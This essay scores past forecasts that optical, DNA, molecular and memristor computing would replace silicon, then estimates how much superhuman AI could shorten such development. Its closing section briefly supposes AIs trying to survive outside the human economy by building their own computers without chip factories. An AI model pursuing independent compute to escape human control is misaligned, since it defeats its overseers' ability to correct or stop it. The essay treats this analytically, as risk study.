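The count below adds six forecasts to the 33 in the four earlier sections. Two come from an interview with HP's Stanley Williams in MIT Technology Review's *Computing After Silicon* (1999). Williams hoped to assemble a 16-bit molecular memory in a square 100 nanometres wide within two years and build a whole computer by chemistry alone within ten. HP's 2002 prototype, which Datamation described, held 64 bits but took up 100 times the area he had hoped for.

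Wired magazine forecast in July 2000 that, if progress stayed steady, molecules would within a decade do nearly everything silicon did. The same article reported that Jim Klemic, a Yale researcher, considered talk of replacing silicon in five or ten years silly (reposted on the Moletronica blog page *High electron mobility in nano-composite thin film transistors*, 2013). In 1993 the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler expected devices to reach molecular size around 2015, according to Elon University. The physicist David Nolte recalled in Galileo Unbound's *Twenty Years at Light Speed* that in 2001 it had seemed reasonable to expect all-optical computers by 2020.

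The table lists every forecast that is due and clear enough to score. An asterisk marks a sceptic.

| Speaker and year | Claim | Due date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optical** | | | |
| Gibbs, 1986 | Optical pulses in the fastest processors | 2006 | Partial |
| Huang, 1990 | Optical connections in 30% of supercomputers | 1995 | Late |
| Huang, 1990 | Supercomputers with more photonic than electronic parts | 2000 | Partial |
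| Goodman, 1990* | No commercial general-purpose optical computer | 2000 | Hit |
| Nolte, 2001 | All-optical computers | 2020 | Partial |
| **DNA** | | | |
| Fischetti, mid-1990s* | No practical device for decades | About 2015 | Hit |
| Times Higher Education, 1996 | DNA computers faster than ordinary ones | 2006 | Missed |
| **Molecular** | | | |
| Drexler, 1993 | Computing devices of molecular size | 2015 | Missed |
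| Williams, 1999 | A 16-bit memory 100 nanometres wide | 2001 | Missed |
| Williams, 1999 | A computer built entirely by chemistry | 2009 | Missed |
| Reed and Tour, 1999 | Molecular memory | 2004 | Missed |
| "Some researchers", 2000 | Molecules replace transistors in circuits | 2010 | Missed |
| Wired, 2000 | Molecules do nearly everything silicon does | 2010 | Missed |
| Klemic, 2000* | Silicon not replaced | 2010 | Hit |
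| DARPA, 2002 | A working 16-kilobit memory | 2004 | Late |
| HP, 2002 | Molecular devices augment silicon chips | 2012 | Missed |
| Williams, 2002 | First products | 2012 | Missed |
| Heath and Ratner, 2003 | Molecules as active parts of circuits | 2023 | Partial |
| **Memristor** | | | |
| Williams, April 2010 | A rival to flash with twice the capacity | 2013 | Partial |
| Williams, August 2010 | Consumer products containing ReRAM | 2013 | Partial |
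| Williams, 2011 | A replacement for flash | 2013 | Partial |
| Williams, 2011 | A competitor to DRAM | 2015 | Missed |
| HP, 2014 | Memory modules | 2016 | Missed |
| HP, 2014 | A computer built around memristors | 2020 | Missed |
| Scientific American, 2014 | A replacement for the transistor | 2020 | Missed |
| HP and SanDisk, 2015 | Permanent memory as fast as DRAM | 2020 | Missed |

Another 12 forecasts were unscorable, and one, Williams's claim that molecular switches would extend Moore's law by 50 years, is not due until 2053. The totals depend on what we leave out:

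| Forecasts counted | Hit | Late | Partial | Missed | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except the one not yet due (38) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 12 |
| Without unscorable claims (26) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 14 | – |
| Without sceptics (33) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Without either (23) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 | – |

All three hits came from sceptics, who only needed nothing to change by a certain year. Of the 23 optimistic forecasts that can be scored, 61% missed.

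HP and its staff made 11 of those 23 forecasts, of which three were partial and eight missed. The other 12 did somewhat better, with two late, four partial and six missed. HP's forecasts therefore worsen the overall results, but none of the other optimistic forecasts was a hit either.

### A moving target

Silicon keeps improving between a rival's first promising measurement and its first sale. If silicon's performance doubles every T years and the rival starts out L times better, its lead lasts for:

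T × log₂(L) years

This assumes that the rival's own design does not improve in the meantime.

| Starting lead | Silicon doubles every 2 years | Silicon doubles every 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |
| 100 times | 13.3 years | 23.3 years |

In 1990, Bernard Soffer set the condition that optical computers be 10 to 100 times better than electronic ones. If a company had started work that year and needed ten years to reach the market, silicon's performance would have doubled five times in the meantime, a 32-fold gain. To meet the condition in 2000, the optical design would have had to be 320 to 3,200 times better than the silicon of 1990.

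*Time* suggested that optical computers could be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the best supercomputers of 1990. If supercomputers doubled in power every two years, that lead would have shrunk to between 3 and 31 times after ten years. Most of that range would still have met Soffer's lower figure, but even the top of it would have fallen far short of the higher one.

Clock rates rose even faster. Communications of the ACM noted a nearly hundredfold increase by 2000, equivalent to doubling every year and a half.

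Silicon's progress only partly explains why optical logic failed to replace it. *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* (Iwai, 2009) describes how clock rates stopped rising at about 3 gigahertz in the 2000s because faster chips used too much power. If silicon's rising speed had been the main obstacle, optical processors should have become competitive then. But they still used more energy per operation than transistors, which kept getting more efficient.

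Silicon's continued improvement explains even less about why the DNA forecasts missed. An ordinary PC in 1994 could already solve the same puzzle faster than Adleman's DNA experiment, so DNA was ahead only in estimates of what a much larger experiment might do.

The explanation that silicon kept improving fits molecular memory better. HP's 2002 prototype was more than ten times as dense as the silicon memory of the day, a lead that silicon would take about 6.6 years to close. Williams expected the first products in five to ten years, so even products that arrived on schedule could have had no density advantage left.

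Memristors had the least room for delay. In April 2010 Williams expected the 2013 product to store at least twice as much as flash in the same area, but with density doubling every two years, flash would catch up in two years. HP still had no usable chips in 2015. In 2011 Williams made a much larger claim, that stacking memory directly on a processor would bring "20 years of Moore's Law performance improvement", according to PCR's *DRAM next for disruptive new memory technology* (2011). At the same rate of doubling, that is about a thousandfold improvement. A lead that large would have survived a long delay, but HP never built the stacked chip.

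### One good device

Forecasters in all four fields had seen a switch, a memory cell or a test-tube reaction work, and many assumed the rest of the computer would follow in time. According to Gaughan's *Is the Lighted Path Still the Way to Go?*, Alan Huang wrote in 1984 that the barriers to optical computing were less technological than "of imagination". In 2000 James Tour told the Houston Chronicle that what remained was "just a technology problem" that a smart graduate student would solve one day (Fowler, *It's an extraordinarily small world, after all*, 2000).

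Mark Reed joked to Wired about a schedule for molecular electronics. He said the first integrated circuit had come 11 years after the first transistor, and since his team had just built the first molecular transistor, "now we've got 11 years". The reporter thought the remark was more glib than true. The comparison was also wrong because the team's device, unlike a transistor, could not amplify a signal.

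In its review *Moletronics II*, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, doubted that a high-performance molecular computer would be useful if it still needed CMOS for amplification.

HP's molecular project is a partial exception, because HP already had a design for a whole computer. Williams complained in 1999 that other researchers were struggling to make "a single brick" in the hope of working out later how to build with it. HP's engineers had made an experimental computer called Teramac from cheap, faulty silicon chips, with 220,000 known defects. Teramac had so many spare connections that software could find the bad parts and route signals around them. Williams expected molecular circuits to work in the same way.

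HP's forecasts missed even though it had thought about the whole system before it had a reliable device. Mapping the faulty parts so that a computer can avoid them helps only if the other parts keep working, and in the 2007 Caltech and UCLA memory, those parts soon wore out.

### Deadlines for silicon

Many forecasters expected silicon chips to stop shrinking. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* mentions predictions from 1977 and 1986 that optical lithography would end. In the 1980s the industry feared a "sub-micron barrier", because theory seemed to rule out printing details much smaller than the wavelength of the light. According to siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography*, the industry officially planned to switch to X-rays, which would have required synchrotrons. Chipmakers instead found ways to keep using optical lithography.

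By the late 1990s the predictions had become more specific. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Quantum Leaps*, the "smart money" in 1997 expected silicon to last about four more generations, until chip features shrank to 70 nanometres. Chipmakers had passed that size by 2006. Gordon Moore said the same year, 1997, that he expected the shrinking to end in 2017. Williams expected it to end in about 2010, and a sceptical article in MIT Technology Review cited a "widely accepted" estimate of 2014. According to a summary by the Art Bell Archive (2000), the physicist Michio Kaku said on a radio show in January 2000 that silicon would stall around 2015 and force a move to DNA, protein and quantum computers.

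All these dates have passed, and chipmakers are still fitting more transistors onto chips. The forecasters had typically extrapolated one measurement to an impossible value, and engineers then changed something else. Moore had shown his audience a part of a Pentium chip only several molecular layers thick. It was probably the insulating film under the gate, which Intel made from a different material ten years later. According to Chip History, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson's record on Moore's law is 38 to 0 by his own count.

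Williams's forecast of factory costs was more accurate. He expected a leading factory to cost $30 billion by 2010, and thought there would eventually be only one or two in the world, paid for largely by governments. Leading factories now cost roughly that much, about 15 years later than he expected. Only a few companies can afford them, and governments subsidise many of them. But the rising cost did not open the market to an alternative to silicon.

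Forecasters often treated the date when they expected silicon to reach its limits as a deadline for its rivals. Williams called 2010 "frighteningly close" and argued that a successor had to be ready by then. IBM later reasoned the same way about nanotubes and was wrong.

The industry's own 2001 roadmap made a similar mistake. The Japanese edition, published by the electronics industry association JEITA, predicted that redesigned silicon transistors and new kinds of memory would be ready for manufacture within about ten years. It predicted that logic devices other than silicon-style transistors would follow between 2010 and 2016, though it noted that this involved a lot of speculation. Magnetic memory and the FinFET arrived roughly on time, but no new kind of logic device has taken over. The 2007 roadmap, as Iwai describes it, predicted that materials such as germanium and gallium arsenide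 would replace silicon in the transistor's channel from the 22-nanometre generation, but Intel made that generation with silicon fins.

The belief that silicon was about to stop improving most influenced molecular electronics and memristors, because HP expected flash cells to stop shrinking. It also encouraged optical research in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Blizovsky's *The computer of the next century*. It had the least influence on DNA computing, whose supporters mostly based their case on the number of molecules in a test tube.

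### Promises and money

A forecast can also help raise money. Choi and Mody argue that to understand the chip industry, historians have to ask how silicon's rivals won support from organisations as well as why they failed. The sociologist Harro van Lente describes how promises turn into obligations. Once funders accept a promise, researchers have to show progress towards it, and competitors feel they have to join in.

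In 1990, Time reported that 13 Japanese companies had joined a ten-year government research programme on optical computing, and suggested this might be the best evidence that Huang was on to something big. But the programme showed only that other people had been persuaded. If each country treats the other's spending as evidence that the technology will work, both can keep spending even if neither has built a better device.

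Small companies had a more direct reason to sound confident, because they needed investors. California Molecular Electronics, which had four full-time employees, raised $721,434 by selling shares to the public on its website. In 2002 its president said that a molecular memory could be complete in less than two years, given enough funding and the right partner, according to Semiconductor Digest's *CALMEC hopes to build a company a single-molecule switch at a time* (2002). The scorecard excludes this forecast because its conditions would let the company blame a lack of money if no memory appeared.

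Researchers also promised different things to different audiences. Mody describes how Richard Smalley, the Nobel-winning chemist at Rice University, talked about a space elevator when seeking support for nanotube research from officials and donors. But Smalley consistently thought electronics was the more achievable and profitable use.

A large company can sensibly fund a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, so the missed forecasts don't show that most of the forecasters were dishonest. In 1999, Williams told MIT Technology Review that "every intelligent investment portfolio has a few long shots". But he gave dates for HP's long shot without estimating its chance of success, so readers could easily mistake the dates for a schedule.

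The need for funding better explains why silicon's rivals made such bold, public forecasts than why those forecasts failed. Times Higher Education, Wired and Scientific American also made forecasts that missed, though they had little to gain and weren't trying to build the devices. Engineers working on silicon needed investors too, but their forecasts did much better, partly because a whole industry was spending heavily to make them come true. The need for funding explains least about DNA computing, whose founder said within months that it was too early for great optimism.

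### If silicon had stood still

One way to separate the four cases is to imagine that silicon had stopped improving on the day of each forecast.

DNA computing would not have replaced silicon even with better laboratory equipment, because the amount of DNA needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in the puzzle. Each improvement in equipment could only have added a few variables to the largest solvable puzzle.

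Optical logic is difficult because one beam of light has only a weak effect on another. Galileo Unbound lists four remedies: a more responsive material, a longer path through it, a more tightly focused beam, or mirrors that send the light through repeatedly. Most of these have drawbacks. A longer path makes the switch bigger, for example, and mirrors make it sensitive to small errors in size or temperature.

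Physicists have shown that a single photon can switch a beam of light. Communications of the ACM reported that Vladan Vuletić's group at MIT did this by trapping about 20,000 caesium atoms between mirrors and cooling them to a few millionths of a degree above absolute zero. An efficient optical switch is physically possible, but nobody knows how to put a billion of them on a chip.

Molecular electronics failed mainly because its devices were hard to fabricate, especially the contacts between molecules and electrodes. A pause in silicon's progress would have given researchers more time to solve these problems, but they would have needed a lot of it.

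Memristors would have gained the most from a pause in silicon's progress. HP would have had time to make its cells uniform, and the flash price it had to beat would have stayed fixed.

All four technologies found uses other than replacing silicon. Light carries data, DNA circuits detect disease in laboratory tests, molecules work as sensors, and resistive memory is built into small silicon chips. By 2018 every major cloud company had optical transceivers in its data centres (IEEE Spectrum, 2018). In most of these uses, the new medium does a job that silicon does badly and passes the result to silicon. Some researchers had expected this, including Thomas Mallouk, a co-founder of Reed and Tour's company, who told Wired in 2000 that he foresaw hybrids of silicon and molecules.

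### If silicon slows down

The best objection to using this record as a guide is that silicon may no longer be improving as quickly. According to SemiWiki, the industry's 2015 roadmap forecast that transistor gates would stop getting shorter in 2021, mainly because further shrinking would cost too much. That forecast has held up much better than the earlier ones. Gates have hardly shrunk in recent generations, and chipmakers have packed transistors more tightly by other means. Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026) puts gate lengths in advanced chips below 15 nanometres, where current leaks through transistors even when they are off.

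TSMC's plans show how much silicon's progress has slowed. The company began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and scheduled the next full generation, A14, for 2028. In April 2025 it said that A14 would fit at least 20% more logic into the same area and use up to 30% less power at the same speed. If density rises 20% every three years, it takes about 11 years to double. Silicon would then need about 38 years to catch up with a rival technology that was ten times denser, compared with 6.6 years if density doubled every two years. Closing a tenfold gap in power use would take about 19 years at A14's rate of improvement.

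AI has also created a large market for a type of calculation that suits some of silicon's rivals. Galileo Unbound estimates that neural networks spend around 90% of their time and energy multiplying tables of numbers. Scientific American's *Light-Powered Computers Brighten AI's Future* reports that Yichen Shen at MIT realized in 2015 that a new optical chip could do this work alongside an ordinary computer.

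Researchers were already combining light and neural networks by 1990. *Optical Neural Networks* (Psaltis and Quio, 1990) reported that interest in both fields was more intense than ever, but that neither had yet offered competitive, practical solutions. The important difference today is that there are customers.

AI companies are also paying for better silicon. AI hardware improves faster than TSMC's transistor density because chip designers gain more by using numbers with fewer bits, adding faster memory and connecting more chips. Much of the recent money for optical technology, including Nvidia's investments in laser makers, has gone into optical links between silicon chips.

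Slower progress in silicon helps a rival only if the rival is already ahead. Nanowerk reports that molecular devices could be 1,000 times as dense as silicon. At TSMC's current pace, silicon would take more than a century to catch up, but nobody can yet manufacture the molecular circuits. Lightmatter has built an optical processor, but even allowing for its higher numerical precision, it would have to become almost three times as efficient to match the best GPUs.

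## Would greater intelligence shorten the wait?

The human researchers who developed optical logic, DNA computers, molecular memory and memristors needed sleep, lost grants, changed jobs and read only a small share of the papers that might have helped them. AI systems much more capable than people would have few of these limits, so they might develop a new computing substrate far sooner than the record suggests.

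Ajeya Cotra thinks that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology after a year or two of inventing things. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her forecast and objects that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for them to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt at this, Damon Binder's estimate that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power in weeks.

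### More researchers, working faster

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research that AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold each year. AI research capacity grows this fast because companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI systems each year and get about ten times as much work out of each unit.

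Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects and calculate that effort must rise about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, so the required increase is 10,000-fold. Even in their cautious scenario, where AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, the increase is ten-million-fold, or 1,000 times what they estimate is needed.

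The factor of ten is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can substitute for missing experiments at a fixed rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that a century of progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. That is a fair defence of their conclusion, but their forecast could then come true without anyone developing a new computing medium.

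AI researchers would have advantages besides their numbers. One AI could be an expert in many fields, which would have helped HP. Someone who knew both the chemistry and the old work on switching in thin films might have suspected years earlier that titanium, not the molecules, was causing the switching.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, looks for delays of this kind when he judges how much extra intelligence would help a field. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

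Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of superhuman AI, list several ways in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might find the answer in existing data, replace one slow test with many quick but unreliable ones, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. It might also combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. A memristor team could, for instance, put hundreds of slightly different oxide films on one wafer instead of testing them in turn.

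Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing a bottleneck. Most of the mapping took place in the project's last two years, with better methods and equipment, and the project finished $300 million under its $3 billion budget. But it still took 13 years, only 13% less than the planned 15.

Perhaps the best reason to discount the record is that calendar time includes years in which little happened. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, lists technologies that took decades to mature, including mRNA vaccines, for which it counts 36 years from the first synthesis in 1984 to mass production. Amodei cites the same vaccines for the opposite view, because their inventor struggled for years to get support from other scientists. Both could be right, since the 36 years include that struggle as well as the laboratory work. The FinFET took 22 years to reach the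 factory, but chipmakers did not need it for about the first ten. AIs that controlled their own budget could avoid many such delays, though they would still have to choose between projects.

### Building with molecules

Eric Drexler, who wrongly forecast in 1993 that molecular-sized devices would arrive by 2015, discussed how AI might speed up engineering in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected experiments to slow AI engineers down, but less than most people would think. He argued that engineers need so many experiments because "bulk technology is unruly". Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because the answer depends on tiny cracks and on how the metal was processed.

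Drexler proposed avoiding this problem with assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects to an exact atomic design. An AI could then calculate how most devices would behave. When it needed an experiment, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million tests at once. Engineers could also design products in simulation before the first assembler existed, which Drexler called "design-ahead". Years of design work might then suddenly be turned into hardware.

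Most of these advantages require an assembler. Until someone builds one, researchers have to work with the imprecise technology that Drexler wanted to replace, as the molecular electronics teams did around 2000.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this first stage could be short. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the same supplement, they point out that nature already has molecular factories. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, follow genetic instructions to join small molecules into complex machines, and some algae use sunlight to double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that designing better molecular machinery looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and expect it to need little testing, though they describe this as their best guess.

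Cells prove that self-copying molecular factories are possible, but they are much weaker evidence about how many prototypes an engineer would need before a very different kind of factory worked. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a first design for something so new would almost certainly run into problems.

The history of protein design supports both sides. In 1981 Drexler proposed designing proteins as the first step towards molecular machinery. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), he describes 40 years of disappointing progress, which ended when AI systems learned to predict and design protein structures. He adds that the chain of developments still needed "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices, and he expects design to be the bottleneck again. But if engineers must build and test each generation before using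 it to make the next, they will have to wait for laboratory work at every step.

### What thinking cannot hurry

Amodei is very optimistic about AI, but he rejects the idea that enough intelligence would transform the world in days. He lists five things that can limit progress however intelligent the researchers are. The examples in the table come from the history of silicon's rivals.

| Limit on intelligence | Example |
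|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Designing, making and testing one new molecule could take more than two years |
| Need for data | Researchers could not tell how molecules were sitting on their electrodes |
| Intrinsic complexity | Atoms settle slightly differently in each memristor |
| Constraints from humans | Chipmakers resist unfamiliar materials and processes |
| Physical laws | A DNA computer needs at least one strand for every candidate it tests |

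Amodei lists hardware and materials science among the fields limited by the speed of the outside world. Many experiments must also run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits eventually, for example by inventing faster experiments, but physical laws would remain a limit.

A physical cycle is one round of making, testing and correcting a real device. In a chip factory these cycles are long. An advanced silicon wafer goes through around 1,000 steps and typically spends about three months in the factory. Engineers then test the chips, look for the causes of the faults, adjust the process and start another batch. They call this yield learning, yield being the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly:

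yield = e^(−D × A)

With an average of five fatal defects per square centimetre, fewer than 1% of one-square-centimetre chips work, but with an average of 0.1, about 90% do. A new device may start nearer the higher defect density, and its makers have to find the causes of the defects one after another, because the worst often hide the rest.

Each batch contains a huge number of devices, so engineers already run many tests in parallel. AI could learn more from each batch and correct several faults at once, but it would still have to wait for the next batch. Twenty consecutive batches at three months each take five years. Factories can shorten the wait by rushing small batches through, but they cannot eliminate it.

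Developing equipment can take even longer. Each supplier for extreme-ultraviolet lithography went through its own cycles of building and testing hardware. AI could design a better mirror or light source in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the machine that polishes the mirror.

Much of the knowledge involved is also missing from the papers and manuals that AI systems learn from. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that AI lacks the "tacit knowledge" that people carry in their heads, and that a computer cannot learn from data that does not exist. The transistor's history supports this point, because AT&T taught other firms how to make transistors instead of leaving them to work it out from its patents. AIs could pick up such knowledge by questioning engineers or practising with robots. Practice would take time, but once one AI had learned a skill, its copies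 would have it too, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it separately.

Better simulation could replace some physical cycles, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to in materials science. But the exact equations quickly become impossible to use as the number of electrons grows, because a quantum simulation has to track all the electrons together. On a grid with ten points in each direction, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers. Describing 28 electrons takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

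Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common kind takes about 1,000 times as long when the number of electrons rises tenfold. Its simpler versions are often wrong by a factor of two about a material's band gap, which largely determines whether the material can work as a semiconductor. AI may well find better approximations. But even a perfect simulation describes only the material someone specified, and a real film contains impurities and defects that nobody has measured.

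### A 20-year project with faster thinking

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real project. Suppose that developing a new device takes human researchers 20 years, of which they spend eight thinking and 12 waiting for physical cycles. If AI thinks s times as fast and gets through the physical work p times as fast, the project takes:

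8/s + 12/p years

| | Physical work at today's speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking at human speed** | 20.0 years | 14.0 years | 9.2 years |
| **Ten times as fast** | 12.8 years | 6.8 years | 2.0 years |
| **1,000 times as fast** | 12.0 years | 6.0 years | 1.2 years |

Thinking ten times as fast cuts the project from 20 years to 12.8. Going from ten times to 1,000 times saves less than ten more months, because hardly any thinking time is left. Combining tenfold faster thinking with half the physical work brings the total down to 6.8 years. For comparison, high-k insulators took about seven years to reach the factory.

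The result therefore depends mostly on p, the speed-up in physical work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, one of which is spent in the shop. They disagree with the pessimists about how much of the remaining time a sufficiently clever mind could eliminate.

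The AIs could raise p by needing fewer physical cycles or by making each one shorter. Suppose the 12 years consist of 24 cycles of six months each. Better planning might make half of the cycles unnecessary, and robots and better equipment might halve the length of the others. The remaining twelve cycles would then take three years, and the whole project 3.8 years. To finish in a year or two, as Cotra's forecast implies, the AIs would have to do without nearly all of the cycles or make each one very short.

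The time saved also depends on how much of a project is thinking and how much is physical work, which varies from project to project. A tenfold speed-up in thinking alone would cut a 20-year project to 5.6 years if thinking took 16 of those years, but only to 16.4 years if it took four. HP's mistake about its molecular switches suggests that better thinking could have saved a lot of time there, while the development of extreme-ultraviolet lithography looks much more like physical work.

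### The four obstacles

Each of silicon's four rivals had its own main obstacle, and better thinking would help with some much more than others.

Greater intelligence would help least with DNA search, because it can't change the mass of the strands. An AI might discover a fast general method for solving the puzzles that DNA search is used for, which would surprise most mathematicians, but silicon computers could run that method too.

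Optical logic is more promising. Physicists can simulate light in a known structure much more accurately than electrons in an unknown material, so AI could test millions of switch designs without building them. It might find one that met all of David Miller's criteria and used far less energy than the S-SEED. But the switch would probably still be too large to match silicon's density, and finding a more responsive material would take laboratory work.

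A better scientist might have exposed the problem with molecular contacts sooner by running Duncan Stewart's test with a plain carbon chain at the beginning. The result would have ended the molecular project earlier, but it would not have produced a molecular computer. Making billions of identical contacts would require control over where each atom goes. An assembler could provide that control, but nobody has one.

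More work would probably have solved the problem of memristor variation, since Intel and Micron got a different kind of resistance-based memory to work in large arrays. AI could speed up that work by comparing more materials, extracting more information from each test wafer and designing circuits that tolerate uneven cells. Much of the work would still be finding and fixing the causes of faulty chips in production, and HP would also have needed cheaper manufacturing to beat the price of flash.

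### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI's recent record in mathematics shows how fast research can go when researchers can check answers quickly. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI that makes a mistake can find it and try again without waiting for materials to arrive or a device to be made.

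Materials research has gone less smoothly. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had helped discover 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. The Stack reported that the company called this equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge and said the materials might lead to superconductors and better batteries. Critics who examined a sample of the predictions found little evidence of crystals that were new, credible and useful. A predicted crystal remains a candidate until someone makes it and measures its properties.

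The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to automate that next step. Its robots mix powders, bake them and identify the products with X-rays, and AI chooses what to try next. According to Chemistry World, the team reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of independent work, at 21 experiments a day.

Leeman et al. (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought many of the supposedly new crystals were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. The X-ray patterns were part of the problem because, as Helix (2026) explains, a mixture of two known crystals can look like one new one.

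In the A-Lab team's *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of the compounds after checking the patterns by hand and found four inconclusive. They removed another because it had been in the AI's training data. They also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Making 36 of the remaining 57 target compounds is still a respectable result, but the scientists took more than two years after publication to settle what the robots had made in 17 days.

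The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). It still stops when a rack jams or a powder runs out, and a graduate student may have to log in remotely to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Researchers can currently see only what goes into each reaction and what comes out, but the laboratory is installing a furnace that will monitor reactions as they happen.

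Other laboratories have measured clear improvements. An OpenAI system connected to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, ran more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Roche said in March that AI had helped it develop a candidate cancer drug 25% faster than usual, Scientific American reports.

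Much of the speed of these laboratories comes from running many experiments at once. That helps when researchers have many independent things to try, but less when each experiment depends on the last, because a powder that needs three hours in a furnace still takes that long. The number of experiments per day is therefore a poor guide to p in the calculation above, and Roche's 25% may be more typical of what AI has so far done for a whole project.

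AI has also designed electronic parts that worked when engineers built them. In December 2024, a team led by Princeton University described a neural network that takes minutes to design the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on wireless chips. The researchers had some of the circuits manufactured, and tests showed that they worked over a wide range of frequencies. Many of the shapes look random to engineers. The AI could explore designs quickly because the equations for radio waves in metal are well understood, but the chips came from a conventional factory.

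None of these projects produced a new kind of switch or memory cell. They suggest that AI has so far sped up design much more than manufacturing. That could change, because automated laboratories are new and the AI behind the A-Lab's 2023 results was much weaker than today's.

### Silicon would speed up too

AI would do less to help a new substrate overtake silicon if it also improved silicon. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and that Google would use the change in a future AI chip. Silicon suits this kind of work because chipmakers have accurate design software, decades of factory data and customers who will pay at once for a small improvement, advantages that developers of a new substrate largely lack.

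Suppose again that a rival takes 20 years to develop and that silicon's performance doubles every two years. Silicon would improve about 1,000-fold, so the rival would have to start more than 1,000 times better to be ahead at launch. If AI cut the rival's development to 6.8 years without speeding up silicon's progress, the rival would need to start only about 11 times better. If AI also made silicon's performance double every year, the rival would need to start about 110 times better.

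The rival is still better off than without AI, but it loses much of what it gained from faster development. Silicon development also has physical cycles, so AI might not speed it up that much, and chip features cannot shrink forever. If silicon neared its physical limits while its rivals still had room to improve, faster research would help the rivals more.

### Enough computing without chip factories

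Almost all the forecasts concerned a market in which a new medium had to be better or cheaper than silicon. Those who could not buy chips, such as a country under an embargo or AIs trying to survive without the human economy, might accept slow and expensive computers that met their needs and that they could build and maintain themselves.

How much computing power an AI needs depends on its software. Today's leading AI systems need data centres full of GPUs, but in *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that a future kind of AI could be trained with "frighteningly little" computing power. He cites the human brain as proof that general intelligence can have a fairly simple core. A brain also runs on about 20 watts and grows without a chip factory. If he is right, a medium far worse than modern silicon might be good enough for such an AI.

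Yudkowsky and Soares describe one candidate, a mechanical computer made of tiny diamond rods that slide and block one another. Drexler analysed it in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He chose rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic circuits, not because he thought they would make the best computer. The design would not have to outperform silicon to be useful to someone who had no silicon. But building it requires an assembler, so the wait would still depend on how many physical cycles it takes to build the first assembler.

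Lowering the standard helps the four media less than it might seem. Optical processors and memristors are made in silicon factories or depend on electronics made there, and even the most advanced molecular memory used silicon wires. DNA circuits can work without a chip factory, but they are probably too slow even for this user.

Old silicon also becomes more attractive if a user needs only enough computing. Engineers in the 1980s made useful processors with far simpler machines than today's factories need, and the process is well documented. Neither those chips nor a merely sufficient new medium would be commercially viable today. For that user, the new medium would have to be easier to make from scratch than a 40-year-old silicon chip.
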